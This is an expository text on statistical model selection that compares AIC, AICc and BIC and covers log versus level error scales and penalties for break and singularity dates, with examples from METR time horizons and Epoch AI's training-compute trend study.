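For least-squares fits with Gaussian errors, AIC becomes n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k. BIC replaces the 2 with ln n, so it penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when there are eight or more observations.

Unlike BIC, AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same source. The measure of predictive accuracy is the Kullback–Leibler information, the average log of the ratio of the new data's true probability density to their density under the model. The true density is unknown but is the same for every candidate, so comparing models requires only the expected log-likelihood of new data.

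The model's log-likelihood on the data used to fit it is too optimistic an estimate. To see by how much, suppose a linear trend model includes the true curve as a special case and has c curve parameters and errors of variance σ².

1. The true curve would leave an expected sum of squares of nσ². Least squares follows some of the random errors, so the fitted curve's expected RSS is lower, at (n − c)σ².
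2. On new observations at the same dates, the fitted curve does worse than the true one, because its parameters contain estimation errors. Its expected sum of squared prediction errors is (n + c)σ².
3. The RSS therefore understates the prediction error by 2cσ² on average. In −2·ln L, the RSS is divided by σ², so the correction is 2 per parameter.

Akaike's general argument gives the same penalty per parameter for many other models. But AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data at the same dates, as if history were rerun with different random errors. Forecasters want to predict later dates, and a low AIC does not ensure that a model will do that well.

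The Bayes factor has a predictive interpretation too. Kass and Raftery point out that the log of the average likelihood is the sum of the scores that a model would earn by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. If the observations are in date order, the Bayes factor rewards accurate short-range forecasts throughout the record. It still gives no direct test of a forecast decades ahead. (Checking forecasts against held-out data is a separate method.)

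The charge of 2 per parameter is accurate for large samples and too low for small ones. AICc corrects it:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The AICc correction shrinks toward zero as n grows but rises steeply when k is a large share of n. With 24 observations, it is 1.2 for the exponential (k = 3) and 4.9 for the pair with a jump (k = 6). With 12 observations, it would be 3.0 and 16.8. The formula is exact for linear models with Gaussian errors and approximate for nonlinear curves. Unlike differences in AIC or BIC, differences in AICc change if the analyst leaves the error variance out of k.

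### Finding the true model or predicting well

Suppose that one of the candidates is the true model. A model too simple to include it will lose under either criterion once n is large enough, because its excess RSS raises n·ln(RSS/n) by an amount proportional to n, and neither penalty grows that fast. A useless extra parameter lowers n·ln(RSS/n) by only about 1 on average, however long the series. By chance, it sometimes lowers it by more than AIC's fixed penalty, so AIC can keep a useless parameter even in a long series. BIC's penalty grows with n, which makes it increasingly likely to exclude the parameter.

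The next table gives the chance that each criterion selects the larger model when growth is truly exponential and the analyst adds one useless parameter. The calculation assumes independent Gaussian errors and a parameter that enters the model linearly.

| Observations | AIC selects the larger model | BIC selects the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22% | 16% |
| 24 | 19% | 10% |
| 54 | 17% | 5% |
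| 300 | 16% | 2% |

As the sample grows, AIC's error rate levels off at about 16%, while BIC's falls towards zero. Statisticians therefore call BIC consistent, meaning that if the true model is a candidate, the probability of selecting it approaches 1. Kass and Raftery cite proofs that AIC overestimates the number of parameters even with unlimited data. They also report that in their own work on large sociological data sets, AIC selects models that are too big and include effects that later research does not confirm.

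Supporters of AIC doubt that the true model is ever among the candidates. Burnham and Anderson, in *Multimodel Inference* (2004), complain that much of the model selection literature assumes it is. World output, for example, has surely never followed an exact exponential or an exact hyperbola. If the truth is more complicated than every candidate, larger models keep improving as approximations as data accumulate, and the analyst wants the best approximation that the current data can support. AIC has the better guarantee for that purpose. Under suitable conditions, the model it selects eventually predicts almost as well as the best candidate, a property statisticians call efficiency.

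The penalty that makes BIC consistent also makes it often leave out small but real effects. Suppose growth accelerates slightly, and the true coefficient on t² in a quadratic in logs is two standard errors from zero. Including the term improves predictions within the period covered by the data, on average, as it does whenever the true coefficient is more than one standard error from zero. With 300 observations, BIC would still leave the term out about 65% of the time, and AIC about 28% of the time.

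Kass and Raftery cite a reply to this kind of criticism, which is that Bayes factors favour a simpler, wrong model only when the two models are so close that simplifying does not worsen predictions. That is nearly right within the record, where omitting the t² term in this example would add about 1% to the squared prediction error. At the last observation, the straight line is only about a quarter of a typical error from the true curve, but after another period as long as the record, the gap is 3.4 typical errors. A forecaster of long-run growth therefore cannot treat a mild acceleration as negligible just because BIC is lower without it.

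AIC is not reliable for forecasting either, because it selects useless acceleration terms more often than BIC does, and those terms also cause most of their error beyond the last observation.

### Objections to BIC's prior

BIC is derived from a Bayesian argument, but the analyst never states a prior. Weakliem (1999), in *A Critique of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, objects that the implied prior may be one that no observer would consider appropriate, and that it tends to favour excessively simple models. An investigator who held this prior would also have to change it depending on how the variables in the data set are distributed.

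In a trend model, the unit-information prior depends on the distribution of the observation dates. For the slope of a straight-line trend, the prior's standard deviation is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the dates. If the record is twice as long with the same scatter around the trend, the prior for the growth rate is half as wide and the prior for the coefficient on t² is a quarter as wide. Nobody's beliefs about economic growth depend on the length of the data set in this way.

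The width matters because a wide prior wastes more probability. Spitzner, a statistician at the University of Virginia, gives an exact formula for a simple case. The data are n observations with mean θ and variance 1. One model fixes θ at zero, and the other gives it a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the sample mean is Z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of θ = 0 is

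√(1 + nτ²)·exp[−½·Z²·nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]

The unit-information prior sets τ = 1. For large n, the formula then becomes √n·exp(−Z²/2), which is what BIC gives. If τ is large, the Bayes factor rises in proportion to τ because of the square root, regardless of the data.

Gelman and Rubin (1995), in *Avoiding Model Selection in Bayesian Social Research*, used the same setting against Raftery. They imagined 100,000 observations with a sample mean of 0.01, which is 3.16 standard errors from zero. If the true mean θ were zero, a sample mean that far from zero would occur less than twice in a thousand samples. Yet BIC gives θ = 0 a probability of 0.68. They blamed the implied prior, which they took to be a lump of probability at zero plus a uniform distribution over every other number. That uniform distribution is improper, meaning that its probabilities do not add up to 1, and this leaves the Bayes factor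 undefined. In their view, BIC does not approximate any exact Bayesian answer.

The last claim is too strong, because Spitzner's formula with τ = 1, which is a proper prior, gives a Bayes factor of 2.1 and the same probability of 0.68. But Gelman and Rubin's example shows how much the result depends on the choice of τ. Someone who expected any effect to be around 0.01 would set τ = 0.01, and the Bayes factor would be 28 to 1 against θ = 0. BIC gives the result you would get by assuming that any effect would be about a hundred times bigger than the one in the data.

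Raftery's defence is that analysts often know a little beforehand, but not much, and that one observation's worth of information fairly represents this. Kass and Raftery recommend BIC as a standard procedure for reporting results when priors are hard to set, and encourage analysts to check whether other reasonable priors would change the conclusion. Raftery later pointed out that some priors reproduce BIC exactly. *Prior-based Bayesian information criterion* (2019) describes this as comforting but notes that these are not real priors, because they are centred on each model's fitted values and so use the data twice.

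A standard procedure at least stops analysts from choosing a prior that gives the answer they want. That is a good reason to report BIC, but it doesn't justify treating exp(difference/2) as anyone's actual odds.

AIC does not avoid the problem. Burnham and Anderson show that it too has a Bayesian justification, with a "savvy" prior on models that depends on n and k. Because the two criteria differ only in their penalties for parameters, converting AIC differences into odds is equivalent to using BIC after multiplying a model's prior probability by √n/e for each parameter, where e is 2.718. The pair with a jump would then start out 5.8 times as probable as the exponential with 24 observations, and about 260 times as probable with 300. Link and Barker (2006) object that such priors strongly favour complex models, and in some cases practically ignore all but the largest in advance. This objection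 is serious if short and long series should have the same prior odds. Burnham and Anderson would answer that larger data sets can support larger models, so the prior odds should change.

Gelman and Rubin would prefer not to choose between models. They would usually fit the larger model and report its estimates with their uncertainty, because they think realistic priors in social science rarely put a lump of probability on a parameter being exactly zero. For growth, this means estimating B and giving a range for it instead of asking whether it is zero. They also object that BIC ignores the purpose of the analysis. This objection arose from a study of social mobility with 113,556 cases from 16 countries, in which Raftery used BIC to support a model with one general pattern of mobility over a model that fitted every country exactly. BIC favored the simpler model by 36, although that model clearly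 did not fit perfectly. Gelman and Rubin accepted it for broad descriptions, but would have wanted the more detailed model for studying how countries differ.

Likewise, an exponential trend may summarize the past century well and still forecast the next one poorly. But a researcher who wants to test whether growth has accelerated needs a rule for how much evidence is enough, and the width of a confidence interval for B does not provide one.

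### The verdicts on the invented example

With n = 24, the three criteria rank the invented example's curves differently. The scores in the last three rows are relative to the exponential, so a negative number means an improvement.

| | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Two exponentials with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| RSS | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| n·ln(RSS/n) | −92.91 | −95.44 | −98.26 |
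| AIC | 0 | −0.53 | +0.64 |
| AICc | 0 | +0.38 | +4.39 |
| BIC | 0 | +0.65 | +4.18 |

The hyperbolic curve is best by AIC, and the exponential is best by AICc and BIC. Adjusted R² is highest for the pair with a jump.

The criteria disagree about the hyperbolic curve because its extra parameter cuts the RSS by 10%, which is more than the 8.0% needed to lower AIC but less than the 11.4% needed for AICc and the 12.4% needed for BIC. The three extra parameters of the pair with a jump cut the RSS by 20%, which is less than the 22% needed for AIC and the 33% needed for AICc and BIC. AICc penalizes the pair slightly more than BIC does because the pair has six parameters, a quarter of the number of observations.

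BIC favours the exponential over the hyperbolic curve only very weakly. The data are 3.5 times as likely under the best hyperbolic curve as under the best exponential, but BIC penalises the extra parameter by a factor of 4.9. Dividing 4.9 by 3.5 gives a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favour of the exponential, well within the range considered not worth more than a bare mention. The Bayes factor against the pair with a jump is about 8, which counts as positive evidence.

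A Bayes factor of 1.4 is so close to 1 that changing the prior can easily reverse which model it favours. The t-statistic for the hyperbolic curve's extra parameter was about 1.5, so Spitzner's formula with n = 24 and Z = 1.5 gives a rough idea of the sensitivity. With the unit-information prior, the Bayes factor favours the simpler model by 1.7 to 1. With a prior ten times as wide, it favours the simpler model by 16 to 1, and with one 0.3 times as wide, it favours the more complex model by 1.2 to 1.

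An analyst who gave the three curves equal prior probability and took BIC at face value would assign about 54% to the exponential, 39% to the hyperbolic curve and 7% to the pair with a jump. Reporting only the exponential would leave out the 39% probability of a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Raftery, Burnham and Anderson, and Gelman and Rubin disagree about much else, but they all prefer averaging over the candidates to basing every conclusion on the one with the best score.

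## Measuring every curve's errors on the same scale

RSS, R², AIC and BIC are comparable only between models that predict the same observations of the same variable. The three curves in the invented example could be ranked because they all predicted the same 24 observations, in logs. It is easy to break this rule by accident, because an exponential is simplest to fit in logs, while software for other curves often works in the original units, which statisticians call levels.

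### How levels and logs weigh errors

Two curves approximate the series 1, 10, 100, 1000. Curve A matches the first three values but gives 1100 for the last, which is 10% too high. Curve B gives 2 for the first value, which is 100% too high, and matches the rest.

| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 10% at the last point | 100% at the first point |
| RSS in levels | 10,000 | 1 |
| RSS in logs | 0.009 | 0.480 |

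In levels, A's error counts ten thousand times as much as B's. In logs, B's counts 53 times as much as A's.

A small error in y is roughly y times the corresponding error in ln y, so least squares in levels is close to least squares in logs with each observation weighted by y². For values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the weights would be 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, and the last point would have 99% of the total. This is why Korotayev and Malkov's curve for world GDP, fitted in dollars, could be so far off for early dates. Least squares in logs gives a 10% error the same weight at any date.

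### Converting a log model's likelihood

An analyst can compare a model of ln y with a model of y after a simple correction. The correction is needed because the likelihood for continuous data is a product of probability densities, and a density is a probability per unit of the variable. The densities are per unit of ln y in the first model and per dollar, person or hour in the second.

Consider a narrow interval from y to y + dy. On the log scale its width is dy/y. The probability that an observation falls in the interval is the same on either scale, so

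p(y)·dy = p(ln y)·dy/y

p(y) = p(ln y)/y

Multiplying over all the observations and taking −2 times the logarithm gives

−2·ln L(for y) = −2·ln L(for ln y) + 2·Σ ln y

The analyst therefore adds 2·Σ ln y to the log model's AIC or BIC before comparing it with that of a model fitted in levels. The parameter count stays the same because taking logs adds nothing to estimate.

For least-squares fits, the corrected score is

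n·ln(RSS/n) + 2·Σ ln y = n·ln(G²·RSS/n)

where G is the geometric mean of the observations. In other words, the correction multiplies the log model's typical residual by G, which puts it in the same units as its rival's. For the series above, G is 31.6.

Suppose a log model of these four points has a typical residual of 0.10, and a rival with the same number of parameters, fitted in levels, has a typical residual of 5. The next table shows the log model's lead in −2·ln L. In the second row, y is measured in thousands, so the rival's residual becomes 0.005.

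| Unit of y | Log model's lead, uncorrected | Log model's lead, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 31.3 | 3.7 |
| Thousands | −24.0 | 3.7 |

Without the correction, a change of units reverses the ranking.

Uncorrected AIC values can look absurd. In 2006, a user of the statistical software R asked its mailing list why a linear model's AIC was 19,760 with the original response but −7,862 with a logged response. The statistician Brian Ripley replied that the second figure was the AIC for the logged data (Ripley 2006, *AIC for lognormal model*). R's standard AIC function does not correct for the transformation. An example on RDocumentation, which hosts manuals for R packages, labels the function's result for a logged response as wrong and recommends another function that detects the transformation.

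The mistake is harder to notice when the gaps are smaller. In a textbook on model selection, Burnham and Anderson (2002) imagine an investigator who compares four linear models of y and then adds a fifth model, of log(y). The fifth appears much better, and the investigator wrongly concludes that nonlinearity is important. Burnham and Anderson also advise keeping every constant in the likelihood when models assume different error distributions. Hyndman points out in *AIC calculations* that some programs leave out the Gaussian constant n·(ln 2π + 1), so two programs can report different AICs for the same model. With 24 observations, the AICs would differ by 68.

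### Additive or multiplicative errors

The correction makes the scores comparable, but the analyst still has to decide what the errors are like. Fitting in levels by least squares assumes additive errors of constant size:

y = curve + e

Fitting in logs assumes multiplicative errors of constant percentage size:

y = curve × exp(e)

Multiplicative errors are usually the better assumption for a quantity that grows over orders of magnitude, because many disturbances are proportional to its size. A census that misses 3% of people misses more of them in a larger population, and a bad harvest destroys a share of output rather than a fixed tonnage. Additive errors can also imply impossible values. If the errors in the series above had a standard deviation of 50, only 5% of the last value, the model would often predict negative numbers for the first two. When a quantity changes little over the record,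 the two assumptions are nearly equivalent.

Xiao, White and colleagues (2011) tested this on real data in *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*. They collected 471 biological data sets in which one trait varies as a power of another, as metabolic rate does with body mass. They fitted each in levels and in logs, and compared the two error models by AICc with the 1/y factor included. Multiplicative errors fitted better in 68.6% of the data sets and additive errors in 16.6%, while AICc did not clearly favor either in the remaining 14.8%. These are not time series, but many have the same wide range of values.

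Fitting a curve in logs rather than levels can change the scientific conclusion. One theory predicts that mammals' metabolic rate rises as body mass to the power 0.75. Fitting in logs gave an exponent of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.76), while fitting the same data in levels gave 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94), which seemed to refute the theory. Xiao and colleagues found that AICc was 306 lower with multiplicative errors, which fitting in logs assumes, so the estimate of 0.74 was more trustworthy.

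They also simulated data with known errors, basing the simulations on existing data sets. When the errors were multiplicative, fitting in logs estimated the exponent better for 91% of these data sets. When the errors were additive, fitting in levels did better for nearly all of them. With the wrong method, a nominal 95% confidence interval sometimes contained the true value only about 20% of the time. So logs are not always right, but wrongly assuming additive errors can also cause large biases. In *Minimizing bias in biomass allometry*, Mascaro, Litton and colleagues (2011) found that models that assumed additive errors biased estimates of forest biomass by up to 100% in young forests, where the values are small.

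Constant percentage errors are still an approximation. Estimates of ancient populations are probably less accurate than modern censuses, even in percentage terms, so there is reason to give them less weight. Converting a log model's forecast back to levels by exponentiating it gives the median of y. The mean is higher by a factor of exp(σ²/2), where σ is the typical residual. This makes the mean about 1% higher than the median when σ is 0.144 and 65% higher when σ is 1.

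### A hyperbola fitted to METR's time horizons

In August 2025, a forum post claimed that AI progress was following a hyperbola with a singularity only months away, but the claim depended on mixing levels and logs.

The data were METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success:

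P(success) = 1/(1 + exp[−β·(ln h − ln t)])

Here t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. The chance of success also varies between tasks near the horizon, rather than being one half for each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

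Horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300. METR's formula uses only the logarithm of task length, so logs are also the natural scale for errors in the horizon h. Logs are an imperfect scale of difficulty, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

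The forum post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, appeared on LessWrong soon after METR published its result for GPT-5. Its author reasoned by analogy with condensed matter physics, where some quantities diverge as a power of the distance to a critical point, and fitted

H = C/(T − t)^q

This is the hyperbolic model with q = 1/B. The author fixed q and estimated C and T, so the curve had as many free parameters as an exponential. With q = 1, its mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and the singularity date was November 2025. Higher values of q fitted better and moved the date to May 2026 (q = 2) and November 2026 (q = 3). The author expected AI that could do any task a professional software engineer can, not infinite capability.

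The error kept falling until q reached 40, but the author considered values above 3 implausible. A q of 40 means a B of 0.025, so the best-fitting hyperbolas were close to the exponential that they seemed to outperform.

A commenter, gjm, read the author's published code and found why the exponential had looked poor when errors were measured in hours. The code fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in hours, but fitted the exponential by minimising squared errors in the log of hours. When gjm refitted the exponential in hours, its squared error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. (A longer reply by gjm put the hyperbola at 0.209, which does not change the ranking.) The exponential also fitted better when gjm fitted both curves in logs. The author checked, agreed completely, and added a note to the post that there was "so far no experimental confirmation"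 of the hyperbola.

Since the two curves have the same number of parameters, the BIC difference is n·ln(0.141/0.107), or about 3.3 for a dozen models. That would be positive evidence for the exponential if errors had a constant size in hours, but they almost certainly do not. The refitted exponential gives 2 hours 15 minutes at GPT-5's release, almost exactly METR's estimate, but only about 0.05 seconds at GPT-2's, compared with METR's 2 seconds. This error of a factor of nearly 40 has no visible effect on the sum of squares in hours.

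The refitted curve also doubles every four and a half months, compared with seven months in METR's original fit in logs. If growth had been exponential throughout, fits in hours and in logs should have given similar rates, apart from noise. The gap is weak evidence that growth has accelerated, because the fit in hours relies on a handful of recent models. So gjm's correction removed the evidence for this hyperbola without showing that growth was steady. Epoch AI's stronger evidence of acceleration comes from fits in logs.

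Ge and colleagues later compared a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid, fitted to the time horizons themselves, with 340 for METR's exponential, fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. They acknowledged that the two figures were not directly comparable. Fitting to the horizons themselves has become riskier since then because it gives most of the weight to the longest ones. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

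### The same observations

Even on a common scale, scores are comparable only if the models were fitted to the same data points. In the invented example, n·ln(RSS/n) is −92.91 for the exponential. If the same curve were fitted to only 20 of the 24 observations with the same RSS/n, the score would be −77.43, more than 15 points worse for an equally close fit. Burnham and Anderson give the example of a model fitted to 140 observations and another fitted to 133 after seven outliers were deleted, and an AIC comparison between the two is invalid. An analyst with a good reason to exclude an observation should exclude it for every model and refit them all. The same applies to zeros, which a log model cannot use.

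The BIC values must also come from the same version of the data. METR now publishes horizons from a larger set of tasks than it used in 2025, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements, so a BIC calculated from the old horizons cannot be compared with one calculated from the new.

Interpolated values should not count as observations. Some historical data sets contain estimates for a few dates and fill in the years between them with a smooth curve. A trend model that matches those years is partly matching the interpolation formula, and counting those years as observations inflates the sample size, n. If the gaps were filled at a constant growth rate, they would favour an exponential within each gap, whatever the population or economy actually did.

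## Break dates, singularity dates and other parameters BIC miscounts

BIC's penalty of ln n per parameter comes from approximating the likelihood as a bell curve around a single peak. The approximation works if the likelihood is smooth, its peak lies inside the range of allowed values, and the peak narrows in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations, n, grows. The slope of an exponential trend meets these conditions, but break dates and singularity dates, which distinguish many accelerating curves from an exponential, often do not.

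### The date of a jump

Suppose a series jumps from one level to another at date τ. Moving the fitted τ past an observation transfers that observation to the other segment, so the likelihood changes in steps. Siegmund, in *Model Selection in Change-Point Like Problems via a Modified Bayes Information Criterion*, points out that BIC's derivation does not apply to such problems because the likelihood is not differentiable.

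The peak also narrows faster than 1/√n. If the fitted date is wrong by five observations, the curve misses those five by the full size of the jump, so a large jump is easy to locate to within a few observations whether the series has 50 or 5,000. As a share of the record, the uncertainty in τ therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Averaging the likelihood over all possible dates gives about 1/n times its peak value, so the date of a jump adds a penalty of −2·ln(1/n) = 2·ln n, the same as two ordinary parameters.

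Yao (1988), in *Estimating the number of change-points via Schwarz' criterion*, applied BIC to series whose mean jumps at unknown dates, and counted each date as one parameter. Each break then costs 2·ln n, half for the date and half for the new level. A modified BIC that Zhang and Siegmund proposed in 2007 charges more. On BIC's scale, as Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024), in *Change-Point Detection and Data Segmentation Chapter*, present it, the penalty for m breaks is

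3m·ln n + Σ ln(share of the record in each segment)

The second term, which is negative, arises because each level is estimated only from the observations in its own segment. With 24 observations, the penalty for a break in the middle is 8.1, compared with 6.4 under Yao's count, while the penalty for a break just before the last observation is only 6.3. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz find it counterintuitive that the criterion favours short segments, and report that it performs less well when it is also used to choose the dates. Setting a minimum segment length limits the problem.

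Yao proved that BIC finds the right number of jumps as n grows, if the errors are independent and Gaussian. The proof depends on how much a useless break can improve the fit. A single useless break lowers −2·ln L by an amount that grows more slowly than ln n. Each additional one can lower it by up to about 2·ln n, because two breaks can isolate any run of unusually high or low observations. Yao's penalty is almost the smallest for which the proof works. The proof also assumes that the true breaks keep their relative positions as the series gets longer, whereas a historical series grows only at its end. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz treat such results as a minimum standard for a method, not as a guarantee for any one data set.

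In practice, BIC with Yao's count often selects breaks that don't exist. Bai and Perron (2012), in *Multiple Structural Change Models*, found this in simulations, particularly when the errors were serially correlated. A run of positive errors then looks like a shift in level. Hall, Osborn and Sakkas (2013), in *Structural Break Inference using Information Criteria*, report that counting each break date as three coefficients greatly reduces the problem. They took this weight from a version of AIC that Ninomiya derived in 2005. In their simulations, with 120 or 240 observations, BIC with this weight performed well for both independent and positively correlated errors, while AIC badly overestimated the number of breaks.

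In the invented example, BIC was 4.2 higher for the pair of exponentials with a jump than for the single exponential. Counting the break date as two parameters raises the difference to 7.4 (leaving out the correction for segment length), and counting it as three raises it to 10.5. With the same data, the evidence against the pair goes from positive to strong to very strong.

### Breaks that do not exist

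A kink is a change in slope of size c at date τ, with no jump. Moving τ slightly shifts all later points on the curve by a small amount, rather than a few points by a large amount. If the kink is real, the likelihood is therefore much smoother in τ than it is for a jump, the uncertainty in τ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and counting the date as one parameter is about right.

If there is no kink, c is zero and τ drops out of the formula. Every date then gives the same curve, so the expected likelihood has no peak in τ, and τ is said to be unidentified. In a real series, random errors will still make some date look best, and a search over dates will find it. The usual tests for added parameters don't account for that search, so they overstate the evidence for a break.

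The pair of exponentials in the invented example shows how large the exaggeration can be. If theory had fixed the break date in advance, the pair would have only two extra parameters, a new level and a new slope. A standard F-test would then give an 11% chance of a reduction in RSS at least as large as the one from 0.50 to 0.40 when growth is truly exponential. But the analyst chose the date to fit the data. If that search were equivalent to five independent tries, the chance would be 43%.

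### A singularity date that runs off to infinity

As B approaches zero and T goes to infinity, the hyperbolic curve becomes an exponential, so a very distant singularity has nearly the same likelihood as no singularity. In the invented example, the likelihood falls from its peak as T increases and levels off at 28% of the peak, whereas a bell curve would fall to almost nothing. The average likelihood then depends heavily on how much prior probability the analyst gives to remote dates, which BIC cannot take into account.

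The uncertainty in T is also very lopsided. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises at a proportional rate of 1/D, where D is the time left until the singularity. Fitting the curve estimates 1/D, and when growth is accelerating slowly, a small error in 1/D becomes a huge error in D. Suppose the 24 invented observations are ten years apart. Approximating the hyperbola by a quadratic in logs puts the singularity about 500 years after the last observation. Raising or lowering the estimated acceleration by one standard error moves the date to 250 or 1,650 years after it. A 95% interval runs from about 140 years to no singularity at all.

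Using B instead of T as the parameter removes most of this difficulty, if B can also be negative. A negative B means that growth slows as y rises and there is no singularity ahead. B = 0 is then an ordinary value in the middle of the range, so a penalty of one ln n is reasonable.

An analyst who considers only curves with a future singularity rules out negative values of B, so B = 0, the exponential case, is on the boundary of the allowed range. When growth is exponential, random errors make the unrestricted estimate of B negative about half the time. The restricted search then returns B = 0 and fits no better than the exponential. With 24 observations, the restriction lowers the chance that BIC wrongly selects the hyperbola from about 10% to about 5%.

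Restricting B to positive values also changes the Bayes factor. The prior probability that would have been spread over both signs now covers only positive values, which doubles its density there. In the invented example, BIC favoured the exponential by about 1.4 to 1. Doubling the prior density, and allowing for the small part of the likelihood below zero, changes this to about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the hyperbola.

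T must also be later than the last observation, because y was still finite then. A few high values at the end of a series can push the estimate of T very close to that limit, where the bell-curve approximation fails again.

### Equal parameter counts, unequal flexibility

Two formulas can have the same k and still differ in how many patterns they can fit. The psychologists In Jae Myung and Mark Pitt made this point in *Applying Occam's Razor in Modeling Cognition* (1997). A standard illustration uses two laws that relate the strength of a sensation, y, to the intensity of the stimulus, x:

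Stevens's law: y = a·x^b

Fechner's law: y = a·ln(x + b)

Stevens's law and Fechner's law each have two curve parameters, so BIC penalizes them equally. But Stevens's law can produce a curve that bends upward, one that bends downward or a straight line, while Fechner's law can produce only curves that bend downward. Stevens's law can therefore fit more of the patterns that random errors create, and it sometimes fits data generated by Fechner's law better than Fechner's law does.

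Myung and Pitt later recommended a criterion with an extra term for this kind of flexibility:

−ln L̂ + (k/2)·ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

Here I(θ) is the information in one observation at parameter values θ. Doubling the first two terms gives BIC, apart from a constant for each parameter. The integral roughly measures how many distinguishable curves the formula can produce. It does not grow with n, so BIC drops it, but in a short series it can matter as much as an extra parameter. It can also be infinite if the analyst sets no limits on the parameters.

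The quadratic in logs and the hyperbola with B above zero both have four parameters (k = 4), but the quadratic can bend either way, while the hyperbola can bend only upward. If growth is exponential, the quadratic will have a better BIC than the exponential in about 10% of series with 24 observations, and the hyperbola will in about 5%.

### Trying many formulas

Trying several formulas and reporting the best one effectively adds a parameter that BIC doesn't count, like the search through random predictors in Raftery's experiment. If five useless extensions of the exponential each had an independent 10% chance of beating it on BIC, at least one would do so 41% of the time. Real formulas overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 10%.

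A Bayesian can use the prior to penalize the search over formulas. Suppose an analyst gives the exponential a prior probability of one half and splits the other half equally among five accelerating formulas. Each accelerating formula then starts with odds of 1 to 5 against the exponential. On BIC's scale, that is a penalty of 2·ln 5, or 3.2, almost exactly the penalty for one more parameter with 24 observations. This only works if the analyst counts every formula tried, including those abandoned early because they looked wrong.

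### Simulating the whole search

Instead of working out the right charge for each awkward parameter, an analyst can measure how often the search is fooled.

1. Fit the exponential to the real series and record its slope, its intercept and the size of its errors.
2. Run the full search on the real series, and record how far the best complex curve's BIC is below the exponential's.
3. Create an artificial series with the same dates by adding new random errors to the fitted exponential. If the real residuals are serially correlated, the new errors should be too.
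4. Repeat the whole search on the artificial series, with every formula, every permitted break date and the same rule for excluding outliers.
5. Do this a thousand times or more, and count how often the best complex curve beats the exponential by at least as much as it did in the real series.

If that happens in 20% of the simulations, the original result is weak evidence of acceleration, whatever its BIC difference. The method works for unidentified dates, boundaries and unequal flexibility because it doesn't use k to judge the result. With 1,000 simulations, the estimate of a true 5% rate will usually fall between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The method's main weakness is that it depends on simulating the errors realistically.

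Simulating from the complex curve is just as useful, since BIC may fail to detect acceleration even when it is there. If the fitted hyperbola in the invented example were the true curve, it would have a better BIC than the exponential only about 43% of the time. The exponential's narrow win on BIC is therefore weak evidence against the hyperbola.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute

In 2024, Epoch AI compared four curves for the growth of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The curves were a simple exponential, an exponential with a kink, an exponential with a discontinuity (two exponentials with a jump between them) and a hyperbola. The main data set had 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model was notable if it was highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best on a recognised benchmark. Epoch also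 fitted the curves separately to frontier models, those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

For each curve with a break, Epoch chose the date that gave the lowest BIC, considering only dates with at least ten models on each side. It also ran a 10-fold cross-validation, which fits a curve to nine tenths of the data, measures its squared errors on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth. To see how stable the results were, it drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original data set, by picking models at random with replacement.

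In the table, scores are comparable only along a row, and lower is better.

| Data and measure | Simple | Kink | Discontinuity | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, BIC | 1351.9 | 1358.1 | 1361.3 | 1354.5 |
| Notable models, cross-validation error | 3.27 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| Frontier models, BIC | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 276.1 |
| Frontier models, cross-validation error | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
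| Frontier without two AlphaGo models, BIC | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 261.6 |
| Frontier without two AlphaGo models, cross-validation error | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Google DeepMind's top models, BIC | 186.2 | 160.1 | 152.5 | 193.9 |
| Google DeepMind's top models, cross-validation error | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.42 |

For notable models, BIC slightly favoured the simple exponential, with a difference of 2.7, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 4. Cross-validation slightly favoured the hyperbola. Epoch concluded that no curve was robustly better than the exponential, but that it could not rule out an acceleration.

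The kink for notable models looks like an unidentified break date. The best-fitting date was December 2018, but the 90% bootstrap range ran from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the record. Growth after the kink ranged from 3.9-fold to 107,494-fold a year. Such absurd rates can arise when the search puts the break near the end of the record and fits the last slope to a few models.

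There is strong evidence of a break for frontier models, but growth slowed after it. In the kinked fit, compute grows 3.3-fold a year from the start of 2018, compared with 5.3-fold a year for a single exponential over the whole period. Epoch found a similar preference for a break when it defined the frontier as any number of top models from 5 to 20. It also cites a 2023 analysis by Lohn, which used a different definition of the frontier and found a slowdown after about 2017.

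### How much the count matters

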